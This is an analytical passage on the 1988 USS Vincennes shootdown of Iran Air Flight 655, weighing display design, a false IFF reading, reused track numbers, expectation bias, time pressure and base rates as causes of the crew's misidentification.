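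### The fight and the misidentification

Rogers gave his side in *Storm Center* (1992), a book he wrote with his wife, Sharon. He maintained that he had acted to protect his ship and crew, and told *Nightline* that firing had been the "proper decision". He and his critics often answer different questions, since much of his defence concerns what he knew about the aircraft and much of their evidence concerns what he did about the boats.

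The first question is why the Vincennes was in a gunfight at all. The answer involves Rogers's eagerness to pursue the boats, the helicopter's flight after them, the Iranian shots and the permission from Less. The second question is why the crew mistook a climbing airliner for a diving fighter. That answer must come from the false Mode II report, the unchecked altitude and how people in the CIC passed information to one another.

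Evidence that Rogers wanted a fight does not explain why a petty officer reported that the aircraft was descending, because a cautious captain lawfully defending a merchant ship could have received the same false report. Rogers's honest belief that an F-14 was attacking also does not justify the decisions that took him into Iranian waters.

The fight made the mistake more likely, not only through noise and distraction but also because pursuing the boats had brought the Vincennes close to the centre of an air route. At about 0654Z the ship was 1 mile west of the centre line of airway Amber 59, so any airliner keeping to its route from Bandar Abbas to Dubai would have flown almost straight at it. The crew took the approach on a steady bearing as a sign of attack, but it resulted largely from the ship's position.

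The fight also gave the crew a reason to expect an Iranian fighter. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*, the crew had judged that the Airbus was leading a "coordinated attack" by aircraft and gunboats. Crowe thought it logical to assume that the two were connected, and this was plausible after the fighting of 18 April. But the assumption made an airliner leaving Bandar Abbas during the fight look more suspicious than it would have an hour earlier.

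This weakens Crowe's defence of Rogers. The gunboat fight came first on Crowe's list of problems that the captain could not control. If Rogers had kept his ship and helicopter away after the order to turn south, he would probably have avoided the fight, and most of the other problems would have been less serious.

### The ICAO inquiry and the World Court case

ICAO ordered its own fact-finding inquiry in July 1988. Iran submitted a technical report, but ICAO had to rely mainly on American information for events inside the Vincennes. The inquiry agreed that the crew had mistaken the airliner for a hostile military aircraft. It concluded that the pilots had not answered the ship's calls because they either had not been listening to the distress frequency or had not realised that the ship was calling them. This finding was milder than Crowe's charge of negligence. The inquiry also drew attention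 to the poor coordination between warships and civil air traffic controllers.

In March 1989 the ICAO Council deplored the accidental destruction of the airliner but did not condemn the United States. Iran thought this response far too weak. In May it brought a case against the United States at the International Court of Justice under two treaties on civil aviation. It asked the court to overturn the Council's decision and to find that the United States had broken the treaties and owed compensation. In 1991 the United States objected that the court had no jurisdiction.

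Compensation had been contentious from the start. The Reagan administration offered in 1988 to pay the victims' families, but Time reported that few members of Congress seemed sympathetic at a committee hearing that August. Representative Les Aspin, who led the hearing, said people were asking why the United States should pay while Iran held American hostages. The State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, reminded the committee that Reagan had called the firing a justifiable defensive action. The administration could defend the firing and still offer to pay because it presented the money as humanitarian, not as damages for a wrong.

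In February 1996, almost eight years after the shootdown, the United States agreed in a settlement to pay $61.8 million to the families of 248 Iranian victims, without admitting liability. The families received $300,000 for each wage-earning victim and $150,000 for each of the others. The two governments withdrew the case that month, before the court had ruled on its jurisdiction or on whether the United States had acted unlawfully.

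## Did the displays mislead the crew?

Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed, but the design may have been poorly suited to the task. The crew had about four minutes, during a gunfight, to identify an aircraft from symbols, codes and small numbers. The possible faults lie in how the ship displayed altitude, collected IFF replies, reused track numbers and passed figures by voice. The evidence that these misled anyone on 3 July is much stronger for some than for others.

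### Altitude on the wall and on the console

On the large screen displays, each track had a line showing its course and speed. Operators could add coastlines, range rings, air routes and a label of up to 24 characters for any track, but not live altitude. Once a sailor had labelled the airliner "F-14", the large screens showed the senior officers the wrong label, while the airliner's altitude, which was evidence against an attack, was on a different display.

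The screens also gave a poor picture of the airliner's route. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, the screen in front of Golf Whiskey showed airway Amber 59 as a single line, with no indication that it was 20 miles wide. With the screen set to a range of 64 miles, an aircraft 3 miles off the line would have appeared an inch or two away from it. Rogers later gave the aircraft's distance from the centre line as one reason for his suspicion. But he had also watched earlier airliners keep to the centre, so showing the airway's width might not have changed his mind.

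The character read-out listed eleven kinds of data about a selected track, including altitude but not rate of climb. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, an officer had to read the altitude, remember it and read it again. Between 20 and 10 miles from the ship, Flight 655 climbed about 3,000 feet in just over a minute and a half (roughly 30 feet per second). Two readings taken five seconds apart would have differed by only 150 feet, which a busy officer could easily miss.

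However, the missing altitude trend explains uncertainty much better than it explains the reports of a dive. By General Crist's account, the tactical information coordinator reported the aircraft losing 1,000 feet per mile. At 380 knots, a real descent at that rate would have lowered the altitude read-out by about 1,000 feet every ten seconds, which operators could have seen without a displayed trend. Several operators remembered altitudes of 6,000 to 8,000 feet at launch, but a single look at the read-out would have shown that the system had the aircraft at almost 13,000 feet.

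Crew members could see the aircraft's correct altitude at a glance only if they had selected the aircraft, and Rogers apparently had not. Crist wrote that the captain's selection stayed on the boats, so his read-out would have shown a boat's data until he selected the aircraft.

It is less certain what Golf Whiskey saw, because the tapes do not show which track he had selected. He remembered seeing altitudes, but none above 11,000 feet. The combat information center officer had no console of his own, but he sat at a worktable behind Golf Whiskey and could see his read-out. He may have been the officer who noticed the track climbing and called out "possible COMAIR", although the names are blacked out in the released text. If he was, Golf Whiskey had the right track selected at 0651Z, and the officer read the display correctly.

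While the airliner was low, the Aegis consoles used the altitude sent by its transponder, and during 0650Z they switched to altitude from the ship's radar. Just before impact the two sources differed by about 600 feet, far too little to explain the altitudes the crew remembered. The switch also came about three minutes before the coordinator's reports of a descent.

### The military reply from Bandar Abbas

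The fault in the IFF equipment was more serious because it could give an operator a false reading. The identification supervisor queried aircraft manually from a panel with a range gate, which set the distance from which the panel accepted replies. The gate did not follow a track after he had selected it, so he had to keep moving the gate by hand.

The supervisor selected Flight 655 as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The aircraft's symbol moved towards the ship while the gate stayed near the airfield, so a military aircraft on the ground could have answered a query he thought he was sending to the airliner. The table assumes he set the gate at 47 miles and did not move it.

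| Time | Airliner's distance from the ship | Distance between airliner and gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0647Z | 47 miles | None |
| 0648Z | 44 miles | 3 miles |
| 0649Z | 40 miles | 7 miles |
| 0650Z | 34 miles | 13 miles |

The ship's own movement would change these figures by a mile or two. The airfield and the airliner were both on a bearing of about 025 degrees, so an antenna pointed at one was also pointed at the other, and direction could not distinguish the two aircraft.

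The timing does not quite fit. The airliner was only about 7 miles from the gate 90 seconds after the ship first detected it. The supervisor remembered seeing the military code three or four minutes before the engagement, which would be more than 90 seconds after detection. He may have misremembered the time or left the gate near the airfield for longer than 90 seconds.

Normally the ship could not have received a transponder on the ground so far away. If the ship's antenna was 80 feet above the sea and the parked aircraft's was 15 feet up, the horizon would have blocked the signal beyond about 16 miles. But the air over the Gulf that morning formed a duct. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992) explains that such a layer bends radio waves back towards the surface, which reflects them up into the layer again. By repeating this, the waves can travel well beyond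 the horizon.

The ship's weather readings implied two atmospheric ducts, one about 485 feet deep and the other about 78 feet. Electronic warfare specialists in Texas concluded that both would greatly extend the range of the ship's IFF. The analysts at Dahlgren confirmed from the tapes that ducting was also extending the range of its main radar.

Nobody has established which aircraft replied. Bandar Abbas had at least one F-14, about six F-4s and a C-130 transport. Cox considers an F-14 most likely, which would fit the intelligence about code 1100, but Fogarty did not choose between the three types. Fogarty also noted that the C-130 was using Mode I code 11, which an operator might confuse with Mode II code 1100. The tapes record that reply only when the C-130 took off, at about the time of the missile launch. The reply could have caused the mistake, which began four minutes earlier, only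 if the C-130's crew had already switched on the transponder on the ground.

The supervisor also said he had seen Mode III code 6675 along with the military code, whereas the airliner was sending 6760. Fogarty attributed this to faulty memory, and men on the Sides also remembered slightly wrong codes. But an air controller on the Vincennes said he had written down both 1100 and 6675 shortly before the missiles hit. One military aircraft answering in both modes would explain both codes, though the men may simply have repeated each other's figures.

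The IFF antenna also had a minor defect. A routine check after the shootdown found that, of the 16 phase shifters that steered its beam, one had no output and another was slightly weak. The antenna could therefore have picked up an occasional reply from the side. Fogarty did not think any equipment fault had contributed, and the range-gate explanation does not depend on one, because the airfield lay directly behind the airliner.

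The tapes contain no record of the military reply, and Crist called a ground source plausible but impossible to verify. A ground source is still the best explanation available, because it accounts for a reading that appeared briefly on the panel but never in the system's own data. It also explains why the tactical information coordinator got only a civilian reply when he repeated the query. That reply should have raised doubts about the earlier military one.

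Crowe did not consider the false code a critical error, because an attacker could use a civilian code or none at all. Crist, however, wrote that the code gave the crew a "positive, authoritative identification" and left the air-defence team convinced. Crowe is right that the code proved little, but Crist's description fits the crew's behaviour better.

### The two aircraft numbered 4474

Another explanation is the change in the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131. It goes back at least to August 1990, when Rogers presented it in a talk at the Naval Postgraduate School. He repeated it in interviews with Dotterway, an Air Force captain writing a thesis there.

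Each ship on the data link had its own block of track numbers. The Vincennes had 4400 to 4576 and the Sides 3400 to 3576. By Rogers's account, the Sides mistakenly gave the airliner a number outside its block, 4130, then briefly dropped off the link and reported the airliner again as 4131. Aegis replaced the Vincennes's number for the airliner, 4474, with 4131 and released 4474, without alerting the operators.

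Meanwhile, according to Rogers, the destroyer USS Spruance had assigned track number 4474 to an American A-6 attack aircraft over the Gulf of Oman. The British warship HMS Manchester then joined the Vincennes's data link, which added the A-6's track to it. When the airliner was about 20 miles away, Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?" Someone typed the number on a keypad instead of selecting the airliner's symbol on the screen, and got data for the A-6, which was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots.

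The tapes support several steps of this account. The Manchester joined the link at 0651Z and reported track number 4474 as a friendly strike aircraft 100 to 120 miles to the south-east. During the next minute, one console on the Vincennes selected 4474 for five seconds. The same console had selected the airliner under that number at 0647Z, so its operator may well have entered the number he remembered.

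| | Flight 655 during 0652Z | Track 4474 when selected | Remembered by some of the crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 25 to 20 miles | 110 miles | 25 miles, with the altitude below |
| Bearing from the ship | About 020 degrees | 139 degrees | |
| Altitude | 8,400 to 10,000 feet | 11,900 feet | 12,000 feet |
| Speed | About 360 knots | 448 knots | 445 and 450 knots, nearer the launch |

The altitudes and speeds match closely. A single reading of 11,900 feet could not show a descent, but someone who then looked at the airliner and read 9,200 or 10,000 feet would have thought the aircraft had dropped about 2,000 feet. This mix-up would explain why the man on the military distress frequency remembered a fall from 12,000 feet.

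Dotterway tried to test the explanation statistically. When she plotted altitude against distance from the ship, the points recorded for the airliner lay almost on a straight line, with a correlation of −0.997. Including the single reading for 4474 weakened the correlation to −0.293. This shows only that 4474 was a different aircraft, which was already obvious from its position 110 miles away. Dotterway took it as support for Rogers's claim that a second aircraft was involved, but it does not connect 4474 with anything the crew said.

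Fogarty had found no "dual designation" of track 4131, meaning that two aircraft had not shared that number on the link, and concluded that no mix-up of tracks had occurred. But the finding about 4131 does not rule out Rogers's explanation, which depends on 4474, a number that belonged to two aircraft in succession.

The timing is a better objection. The system dropped 4474 about forty seconds after the console selected it, so the number was gone by about 06:53:45. By Crowe's account, the captain received correct altitudes until then, and the coordinator's false reports came afterwards. Dotterway also found that the gap between remembered and recorded altitudes tended to grow over time. If the A-6 had been the main cause, the gap should have been widest while its data were in the system.

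Rogers's behaviour also fits poorly with his account. If he heard at 20 miles that the aircraft was descending at about 450 knots, it is odd that he chose to hold fire then. The operator would also have had to overlook a distance of 110 miles and a bearing away from Iran, both on the same read-out as the altitude. The ship did not record its internal voice net, so no recording can show what Rogers asked or heard.

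In a later article, *The Vincennes Incident*, Roberts and Dotterway (1995) more cautiously called the exchange of track numbers "one possible explanation". Cox presents it as fact and writes that the computer reassigned 4474 to the Navy jet. The tapes suggest instead that the number came back over the link from the Manchester. The reused number probably misled one operator briefly and may explain the early impressions of a descent, but it cannot easily explain the reports in the last half minute.

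### Range, altitude and the crowded voice net

Fogarty suggested a simpler mistake behind those last reports. The tactical information coordinator might have called out only the range, which others took for altitude, or he might have misread his display and swapped the two figures.

The range and altitude figures happened to be easy to confuse, because the airliner was at a little over 12,000 feet when it was 12 miles from the ship. After that, its range kept falling while its altitude kept rising. Anyone who mistook the range for the altitude would have seen or heard a descent of 1,000 feet per mile, the rate Crist attributed to the coordinator's reports.

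| Distance from the ship | Recorded altitude | Altitude the coordinator remembered |
|---|---|---|
| 15 miles | 11,000 to 11,400 feet | 11,000 feet |
| 11 miles | Between 12,370 and 12,950 feet | 11,000 feet |
| 10 miles | 12,950 feet | 10,000 feet and falling |

The coordinator's memory fits very closely with his having misread the range as the altitude. From 11 miles inward, the altitude he remembered, in thousands of feet, equals the range in miles. His memory fits less well with the idea that he called out only the range, because he testified that he had given both figures once a mile.

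Crist thought the coordinator could not have been reporting from his read-out, because it showed the altitude rising. Crist preferred a psychological explanation, scenario fulfillment. But if the coordinator had mistaken range for altitude, he would still have been reading real numbers from his display. Both explanations could be true, because someone who expected an attack would be less likely to notice that he was reading the wrong figure.

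A swap of range and altitude cannot explain everything the crew remembered. Several operators put the aircraft at 6,000 to 8,000 feet when it was about 10 miles away. Some of these figures may come from after the missiles hit, when the airliner fell through those altitudes. The swap also does not account for crew members who remembered a descent starting at 20 miles or more, when the range in miles was still much larger than the altitude in thousands of feet.

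The crowded voice circuits made such mistakes hard to correct. The Navy intended net 15, the senior officers' net, for seven positions, but at least six more stations were using it or the alternative, net 16. The load degraded the sound so much that the crew had to switch between the two nets during the engagement.

The operators also did not always follow the standard procedure of naming the person they were calling. The earlier report of a falling altitude, made on another net, included no track number, so listeners could not look up the aircraft and check its altitude. The tactical information coordinator's constant updates also gave anyone with a different altitude reading less chance to object.

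There is no evidence that anyone tried to correct the altitude report and could not get through. The one recorded challenge to the F-14 identification reached Rogers, who acknowledged it. The crowded net probably helped a false report go unchecked, but it cannot by itself explain why the crew reported a climbing aircraft as descending.

The radar system controller's console had no altitude read-out. He reported hearing that the aircraft had dropped 5,000 to 6,000 feet by the time it was 12 miles away, but he could not have checked this at his own position, so his memory of a descent is weak support for the others' accounts. Crowe also doubted that the operators who agreed with the coordinator had all reached their conclusion independently.

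### The recommended changes

Fogarty and Crowe accepted that some of the equipment needed attention. Crowe had watched a partial reconstruction of the shootdown with Defense Secretary Carlucci at an Aegis mock-up at Wallops Island, Virginia. Afterward, he thought a captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest without shifting his attention back and forth between displays.

| Problem | Recommendation | Proposed by |
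|---|---|---|
| No live altitude on the large screens | Reassess the design so that crews could choose to display it | Fogarty |
| No indication of climb or descent | Examine a way to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens | Crowe |
| Important data spread over several displays | Do more human engineering, meaning design around the needs of the people using the equipment | Crowe |
| IFF range gate left behind by a moving aircraft | Investigate a mode in which the gate follows the selected track | Fogarty |
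| Operators' knowledge of the IFF panel | Review training and advise all ships of the class on the panel's settings | Fogarty |
| Degraded voice nets | Find the cause and, if necessary, warn other ships of the class | Fogarty |

Crowe's proposed climb or descent marker addressed the problem on 3 July better than adding only the altitude to the large screens. With the altitude on those screens, the officers would not have had to look down, but they would still have had to remember one number and compare it with the next. The range-gate proposal was also useful, since an operator would no longer have had to keep moving the gate by hand during an engagement.

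None of the published recommendations dealt with track numbers. A simple alert when Aegis changed a track number might have kept the crew from later selecting 4474, but Fogarty had concluded that no mix-up occurred.

On 19 August 1988 Carlucci approved the report and sent it to the Secretary of the Navy for action. Most of the equipment proposals were only for studies, so the Navy could have complied with them without changing any consoles. The inquiry's papers end with that order and do not show which changes the Navy made. Cox mentions none in the account he wrote for the Navy's history office thirty years later. The Navy later tested prototype displays, but those tests do not show that ships at sea received the changes Fogarty and Crowe had recommended.

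## Did expectation or lack of time cause the misidentification?

A misread figure or a reused track number could have started a false report. But the correct altitude and IFF code stayed on the consoles until the missiles hit, and anyone who looked again would have seen them. According to Fogarty, the crew didn't correct the mistake because they perceived what they expected and had very little time.

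### Scenario fulfillment

The expectation account came from the Navy psychiatrist and physiologist who advised Fogarty after the hearings. They suggested that the tactical information coordinator had shown "scenario fulfillment", meaning that he unconsciously distorted new information to fit the situation he expected. In his report for the U.S. Department of Defense, Fogarty wrote that the Mode II code had convinced the coordinator and the identification supervisor that the aircraft was an F-14. They would have expected an F-14 that flew at the ship and ignored warnings to be attacking, and the coordinator then reported altitudes consistent with an attack.

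Fogarty wrote that stress, unconscious distortion and "task fixation" (focusing so closely on one job that one forgets others) "may have played a major role". General Crist was firmer and called the experts' explanation the most reasonable one. He quoted their view that when a man has no doubt about what he is facing, "the mind may reject incongruent data". He cited the petty officer's yelling and habit of filling every gap on the voice net as signs of agitation.

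Fogarty also proposed a social cause. He thought the petty officer saw the anti-air warfare coordinator as inexperienced and weak, and so took the lead himself. This would explain how a man whose job was managing track data came to shape the senior officers' picture of the air battle. The petty officer said he did not want the officers to forget the aircraft while they fought the boats. Both explanations could be true, since he would have had less reason to remind them if he had trusted the coordinator to keep the captain informed.

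Golf Whiskey also had expectations. He admitted that he was influenced by the holiday warning, the F-14s' move to Bandar Abbas, an earlier sighting of an Iranian F-14 using code 1100, the patrol plane to the west and the gunfight. Crist wrote that Golf Whiskey had relied on one or two petty officers, "buttressed by his own preconceived perception of the threat". He therefore did not check a report that he already found believable and that came from colleagues he trusted more than data.

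The psychologist Viki McCabe takes the expectation account further in *How Missed Details Led to the USS Vincennes Incident*, an extract from one of her books in Utne Reader. She argues that the descending jet was part of a theory in the captain's mind, not something he perceived directly. This attributes the error to the wrong man. Rogers heard about the descent from Golf Whiskey, so he believed a false report without misperceiving anything on a screen.

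A Navy medical team also doubted the theory. Its report, which Roberts (1992) quotes from Rogers's book in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, considered it "highly implausible" that five or more people, most of them experienced with the equipment, would all misread their displays in the same way. Roberts treats this team as the one that had advised Fogarty. But it left the ship on 7 August, ten days after Fogarty signed his report, and its task was to assess the crew's mental health. Fogarty had recommended psychological help for the crew, so this may well have been a different team sent for a different purpose.

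The testimony weakens the team's objection because it suggests that the five people did not each see the altitude fall on a display. The sailors on the two distress frequencies, the identification supervisor and an air controller all remembered the same figure, 7,800 feet, but they placed it at different moments between 15 miles and the missiles' impact. One witness remembered hearing the figure after the launch. The aircraft did pass that height as it fell, and the ship's written report repeated the figure. The four men more probably picked up the number from one late reading and from each other than arrived at it by misreading four displays.

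This leaves scenario fulfillment with less to explain, because one man's false reports and several contaminated memories are much easier to believe than a shared hallucination. But the theory still fits some memories poorly. Several of the crew remembered the aircraft as higher than it was when it was more than 30 miles away, an error that did not make it look more dangerous. If the theory also explains this error, on the grounds that a dive has to start from a height, it becomes hard to test because it can explain altitude errors in either direction.

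### What the psychologists told Congress

On 6 October 1988 a panel of the House Armed Services Committee, chaired by Les Aspin, heard five psychologists testify on behalf of the American Psychological Association. Roberts lists them as Baruch Fischhoff, Robert Helmreich, Richard Nisbett, Richard Pew and Paul Slovic. In its summary, the association said that "predictable failings" of human judgement under intense stress, compounded by complex technology, had clearly contributed to the shootdown.

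The fullest press account is Squires (1988), *Peril for Pilots*. Nisbett told the committee that people under stress may treat other people's judgements as fact, and that training can reduce many such errors. Helmreich, who studied airline crews, said that if the men had trained more under stress, they "might have stopped and examined the links in the chain". He expected them only to double-check what was happening, not to reread the manual in a gunfight. Pew cited research showing that people make more errors when they have to switch to a new task before finishing the last one, because they have to keep the unfinished task in memory.

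Pew also warned that operators can give a computer's recommendations more authority than they deserve. This is a real problem with automation, but the men who misjudged Flight 655 neglected what the computer was showing them and believed one another instead.

Roberts objects that the psychologists had read only Fogarty's report and its endorsements, and that they treated his speculation about stress as established fact. She is right that their testimony was not independent evidence of what had happened in the CIC, and "clearly contributed" is a stronger claim than Fogarty's "may". Nisbett's point is better supported than the rest, because Golf Whiskey had described himself doing exactly that, in testimony that did not depend on the medical experts' theory.

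### Would another minute have helped?

Fogarty wrote that "time compression" played a significant role, since Rogers had only 3 minutes 40 seconds between hearing of the threat and deciding to fire. Admiral Crowe thought that even without the F-14 label, the crew would probably have learned nothing more in the time available.

The crew could have made several useful checks in that time. Reading the altitude twice takes a few seconds. The tactical information coordinator repeated the IFF query within the same minute as the Mode II report. A radio call to ask operators on the Sides what they saw would have taken perhaps 20 seconds. Rogers had little attention to spare for these checks because he had two groups of boats to fight and a jammed gun, but several of his subordinates were mainly concerned with the aircraft.

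The tactical information coordinator and the anti-air warfare coordinator were best placed to get the altitude right, and they had much more time than Rogers. Both selected the track in its first minute, so each could have followed it for about seven minutes. The tactical information coordinator nevertheless reported a descent, and the anti-air warfare coordinator later remembered the aircraft at 6,000 to 7,000 feet when the ship engaged it. Lack of time cannot be the main reason for their errors.

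The crew also got an extra minute when Rogers held his fire at 20 miles, but it did not help. They used the time to send more warnings and to struggle with the launch procedure. Nobody is known to have read the altitude back to the captain from a console to confirm it, and the reports of a dive reached him during this delay. A second delay would probably have led to more shouted reports of a descending F-14, because the same men would have held the same beliefs.

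If Rogers had waited another minute instead of firing at 10 miles, however, a lookout with binoculars might have recognised a wide-bodied airliner. At 385 knots, the aircraft would have covered 6.4 miles in that minute, leaving it 3.6 miles away horizontally and at about 14,000 feet (2.3 nautical miles up). Its direct distance from the ship would have been √(3.6² + 2.3²), or about 4.3 miles. Visibility had been 8 to 10 miles earlier that morning, and from his bridge wing the captain of the Montgomery saw the missiles hit.

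Rogers did not think he could wait that minute, with the aircraft already within Maverick range. But he had a deadline only if the aircraft was an attacker. The more firmly he believed it was an F-14, the less time he thought he had to check, so his expectation caused part of the time pressure.

Crowe would have replied that an unidentified aircraft imposed the same deadline. That is true of the last few miles, but it does not explain what the crew did in the preceding three minutes. Real doubt would have given them good reason to spend that time looking for evidence, whereas a crew convinced that it was tracking an F-14 mainly had to prepare to shoot.

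### The same aircraft seen from the Sides

The crew of the frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, is close to a comparison group. They tracked the same aircraft, had the same amount of time, and heard the Vincennes report it as an F-14.

| | Vincennes | Sides |
|---|---|---|
| First radar contact | 0647Z | 0648Z |
| IFF replies the men remembered | Mode III, and several men also remembered Mode II | Mode III only |
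| "F-14" report | Over the internal net at 0650Z | By radio at 0651Z |
| Aircraft's course | Almost straight at the ship | Past the ship |
| Gunfight | Yes | No |
| Altitude remembered near the end | Mostly falling | About 11,000 feet, after a climb |
| Captain's judgement | Hostile | Not a threat |

The frigate's crew initially treated the aircraft as a possible threat. Soon after it took off, the ship's tactical action officer ordered a fire-control radar to lock on to it, and the ship sent a "weapons on target" message over the data link. Some of the crew's memories were also inaccurate. One man remembered the aircraft at 10,000 feet when it was at 2,500, and another remembered a speed of 480 knots when it was flying at about half that. But they did not wrongly believe that the aircraft was diving.

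Their captain, Commander Carlson, stayed calm because he did not assume that a possible F-14 was about to attack. One of his reasons was that F-14s had little ability to attack ships, which would have been irrelevant if he had been sure that this was an airliner. His reaction is a problem for any account in which the F-14 label alone caused the false reports of a descent.

The aircraft was also not flying directly at his ship, which mattered a great deal. The frigate's first rough fix put it 32 miles away on a bearing of about 355 degrees. From there, a course of 210 degrees would have taken it past the frigate at a distance of about 18 miles (32 times the sine of 35 degrees), beyond the range of a Maverick missile. Other positions in the inquiry's papers suggest a closer pass, but not a direct approach.

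Carlson's men were not in a fight, had no military code on their own equipment, and had no aircraft flying at them, so comparing them with Rogers's crew cannot isolate a single cause. The comparison does show that the short time and the word "F-14" were not enough to make trained operators see a descent. Something about conditions on the Vincennes must have contributed, and the crew's sense of danger is an obvious candidate.

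### Errors that fed on themselves

Other researchers looked for the cause in how the ship's crew and equipment worked together. Rochlin's *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes* (working paper, University of California at Berkeley, 1990) treated the shootdown as a failure of control in a complex, large-scale military system. In this view, why a ship with so many trained people could not catch one petty officer's mistake matters more than why the petty officer made it.

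Dotterway answered this question in her 1992 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School using cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves through information about their surroundings. Negative feedback corrects a deviation, as when a pilot who has drifted off course steers back, while positive feedback makes the deviation larger. Dotterway drew the events of 3 July as a network of such feedback loops. According to Roberts, all but one were positive.

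The radio warnings illustrate a positive feedback loop, in which the crew's belief that the aircraft was an F-14 helped produce evidence that seemed to confirm it. Once they believed this, they addressed warnings to an "Iranian F-14" on the military distress frequency, which the airliner had no radio to receive. The crew took the pilot's silence as further evidence of a hostile fighter and sent more warnings.

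The crew received information that could have corrected the misidentification. A repeated IFF query brought only a civilian reply, an officer called out "possible COMAIR", and the ship's receivers detected no fighter radar. The missing radar signals led Rogers to hold his fire at 20 miles. The other two pieces of information did not affect anyone's actions, because nobody had the job of collecting reasons to doubt the identification.

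Rogers's watch arrangements made this more likely. Golf Whiskey was also working the radio and the less experienced coordinator was busy at his console, so each man could reasonably assume that somebody else was evaluating the aircraft.

Dotterway concluded that stress had mattered less than Fogarty thought, and that the crew had chiefly failed to distinguish the airliner from an American A-6 that had been given the airliner's earlier track number. Her account of the missing feedback is better supported than this conclusion, because the reports of a descent clearly went uncorrected, whatever caused them. Roberts defends the thesis but was its principal adviser, so her support is not independent. Rogers also cooperated with the research.

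### How likely was an F-14?

Gary Klein, who studies how people make decisions, has another objection to the expectation account. He thinks it "explains too much", according to *"Expectancy bias" in the USS Vincennes shootdown* (2007), a blogger's summary of a chapter in Klein's *Sources of Power*. If Rogers had held his fire and an F-14 had hit his ship, critics could have blamed expectation for that mistake too, and said he had ignored what American ships had learned about unidentified aircraft. In the month before the shootdown, 125 of those ships' 150 challenges had gone to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners.

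Klein's objection works well against condemning the decision to fire because it relied on expectation. If the reports had been true, Rogers would have been reasoning sensibly, and sensible reasoning includes expectations based on experience. The objection is weaker against scenario fulfillment as an explanation of the altitude reports. Those reports were wrong when they were made, whatever the aircraft turned out to be, and a petty officer who expected an attack could have misread a number, which good reasoning does not excuse.

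The tally of challenges is also biased, because ships challenged aircraft that already worried them. It therefore leaves out almost all the airliners that passed without causing concern. At the rate one Omani control centre handled commercial flights in July, nearly 7,900 would have passed during the 31 days of the tally, and American ships challenged two. The destroyer Spruance, on patrol at the eastern entrance to the strait, issued more challenges than any other ship, so the tally also reflects that ship's location and its crew's habits.

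Flight 655 itself flew on Tuesdays and Sundays. If it kept to its timetable, it crossed the Gulf eight times in those 31 days, and at least six of these flights passed without a challenge. Carlson counted the lack of trouble with earlier flights like these as a reason not to worry.

A better starting point is what normally took off from Bandar Abbas. The timetable for 3 July listed ten civil departures, and the F-14s had flown eight patrols in the previous eight days, or one a day. If we knew only that something had taken off, the odds would be 10 to 1 in favour of an airliner, or about a 9% chance of an F-14.

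The Mode II report changes these odds. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

> odds of an F-14 after the report = odds before × (chance of the report if it is an F-14 ÷ chance of the report if it is an airliner)

Nobody measured these chances, so the following figures are assumptions. Suppose an operator would report a Mode II code for 90% of F-14s and, by mistake, for 1% of airliners. His report would then multiply the odds of an F-14 by 90, raising them from 1:10 to 9:1, or a 90% chance. If he would make the mistake with 10% of airliners, the report would multiply the odds by only 9, and the chance would be 47%.

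The tactical information coordinator then repeated the query and got only a civilian reply. On the same assumptions, 10% of F-14s and 99% or 90% of airliners would give that result. If the two queries are independent, the chance that the aircraft was an F-14 falls from 90% to 48%, or from 47% back to 9%, so the repeat cancels most or all of the first report's effect. It was the most useful check anyone made that morning, but it did not change the aircraft's label.

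The IFF range gate and the atmospheric ducts probably raised the error rate far above normal on 3 July. The operators could not have calculated the rate, but having two conflicting answers should in itself have made them less certain.

The starting odds are just as uncertain. Four considerations change them:

- **Destinations.** Several of the ten departures shared a flight number and a take-off time, so they were probably one aircraft calling at several cities. The timetable seems to describe only six take-offs. Only Flight 655 was bound across the Gulf, and the others were going to cities in Iran. For an aircraft heading south-west towards the ship that morning, the comparison was closer to one airliner against one F-14.
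- **F-4 flights.** Iranian fighters flew 25 two-aircraft patrols from 2 to 15 June, nearly two a day, with significantly more activity than before at Bandar Abbas. These make a military aircraft more likely. But the Vincennes's radar operator had determined that this track was a single aircraft, which fits a pair of F-4s badly.
- **The late departure.** No airliner was due to take off at 0647Z. A crew that took the timetable literally would have ruled out Flight 655, but a delay of half an hour is ordinary. Somebody needed to ask whether the 0620Z flight had already gone. Since it had not, an airliner could have appeared at any minute. On the other side, F-14 patrols had begun at about 0700Z on three of the previous four days, so an F-14 was roughly due as well.
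- **The gun battle.** Eleven F-4s had taken off during the fighting in April, and F-4s took off again on 3 July about half an hour after Flight 655. The crew were right to think that a fight made fighters more likely. Its effect is a matter of judgement, and the table below assumes that it multiplied the odds by five.

The two percentages in each cell assume false Mode II reports for 1% and 10% of airliners.

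| Starting odds | Chance of a military aircraft before the IFF report | After the Mode II report | After the repeated query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten airliners to one F-14 | 9% | 90% or 47% | 48% or 9% |
| One airliner to one F-14 | 50% | 99% or 90% | 90% or 50% |
| One airliner to five military aircraft, because of the gun battle | 83% | 99.8% or 98% | 98% or 83% |

Someone who gave great weight to the gun battle could reasonably have thought a fighter likely, even after the civilian reply, so base rates do not make the F-14 label absurd. But no row reaches certainty after the repeated query, and in the top row an airliner is still more likely.

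The calculation also leaves out evidence that favoured an airliner. Observers had seen Iranian F-14s climb to their patrol stations at about 250 knots, while an Airbus normally climbs at 350 to 370. Flight 655 was climbing at 350 to 360 knots when it was 30 to 20 miles away. A fighter in a hurry could have flown that fast, so the speed was only weak evidence, but it was another reason not to rule out an airliner.

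Even a military aircraft would not necessarily have been attacking. The F-14s had flown their eight patrols without attacking a ship, and the Iranian air force's last confirmed attack on shipping had been in February, when two F-4s fired Maverick missiles at a Liberian tanker. The gunfight made an attack more likely than usual, but the crew still needed evidence of what the aircraft was doing as well as its identity. This is why the false reports that it was diving mattered so much.

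### Which explanation fits which error

The crew made at least three mistakes before Rogers decided to fire, and they do not share a single cause.

| Error | Lack of time | Expectation | Equipment and organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The F-14 label | Weak: more than three minutes remained | Strong for keeping the label, weaker for its origin | Strong: a stray reply on the IFF panel probably started it |
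| The false descent | Weak: the petty officer had followed the track for minutes | Plausible | Plausible: he may have confused range with altitude |
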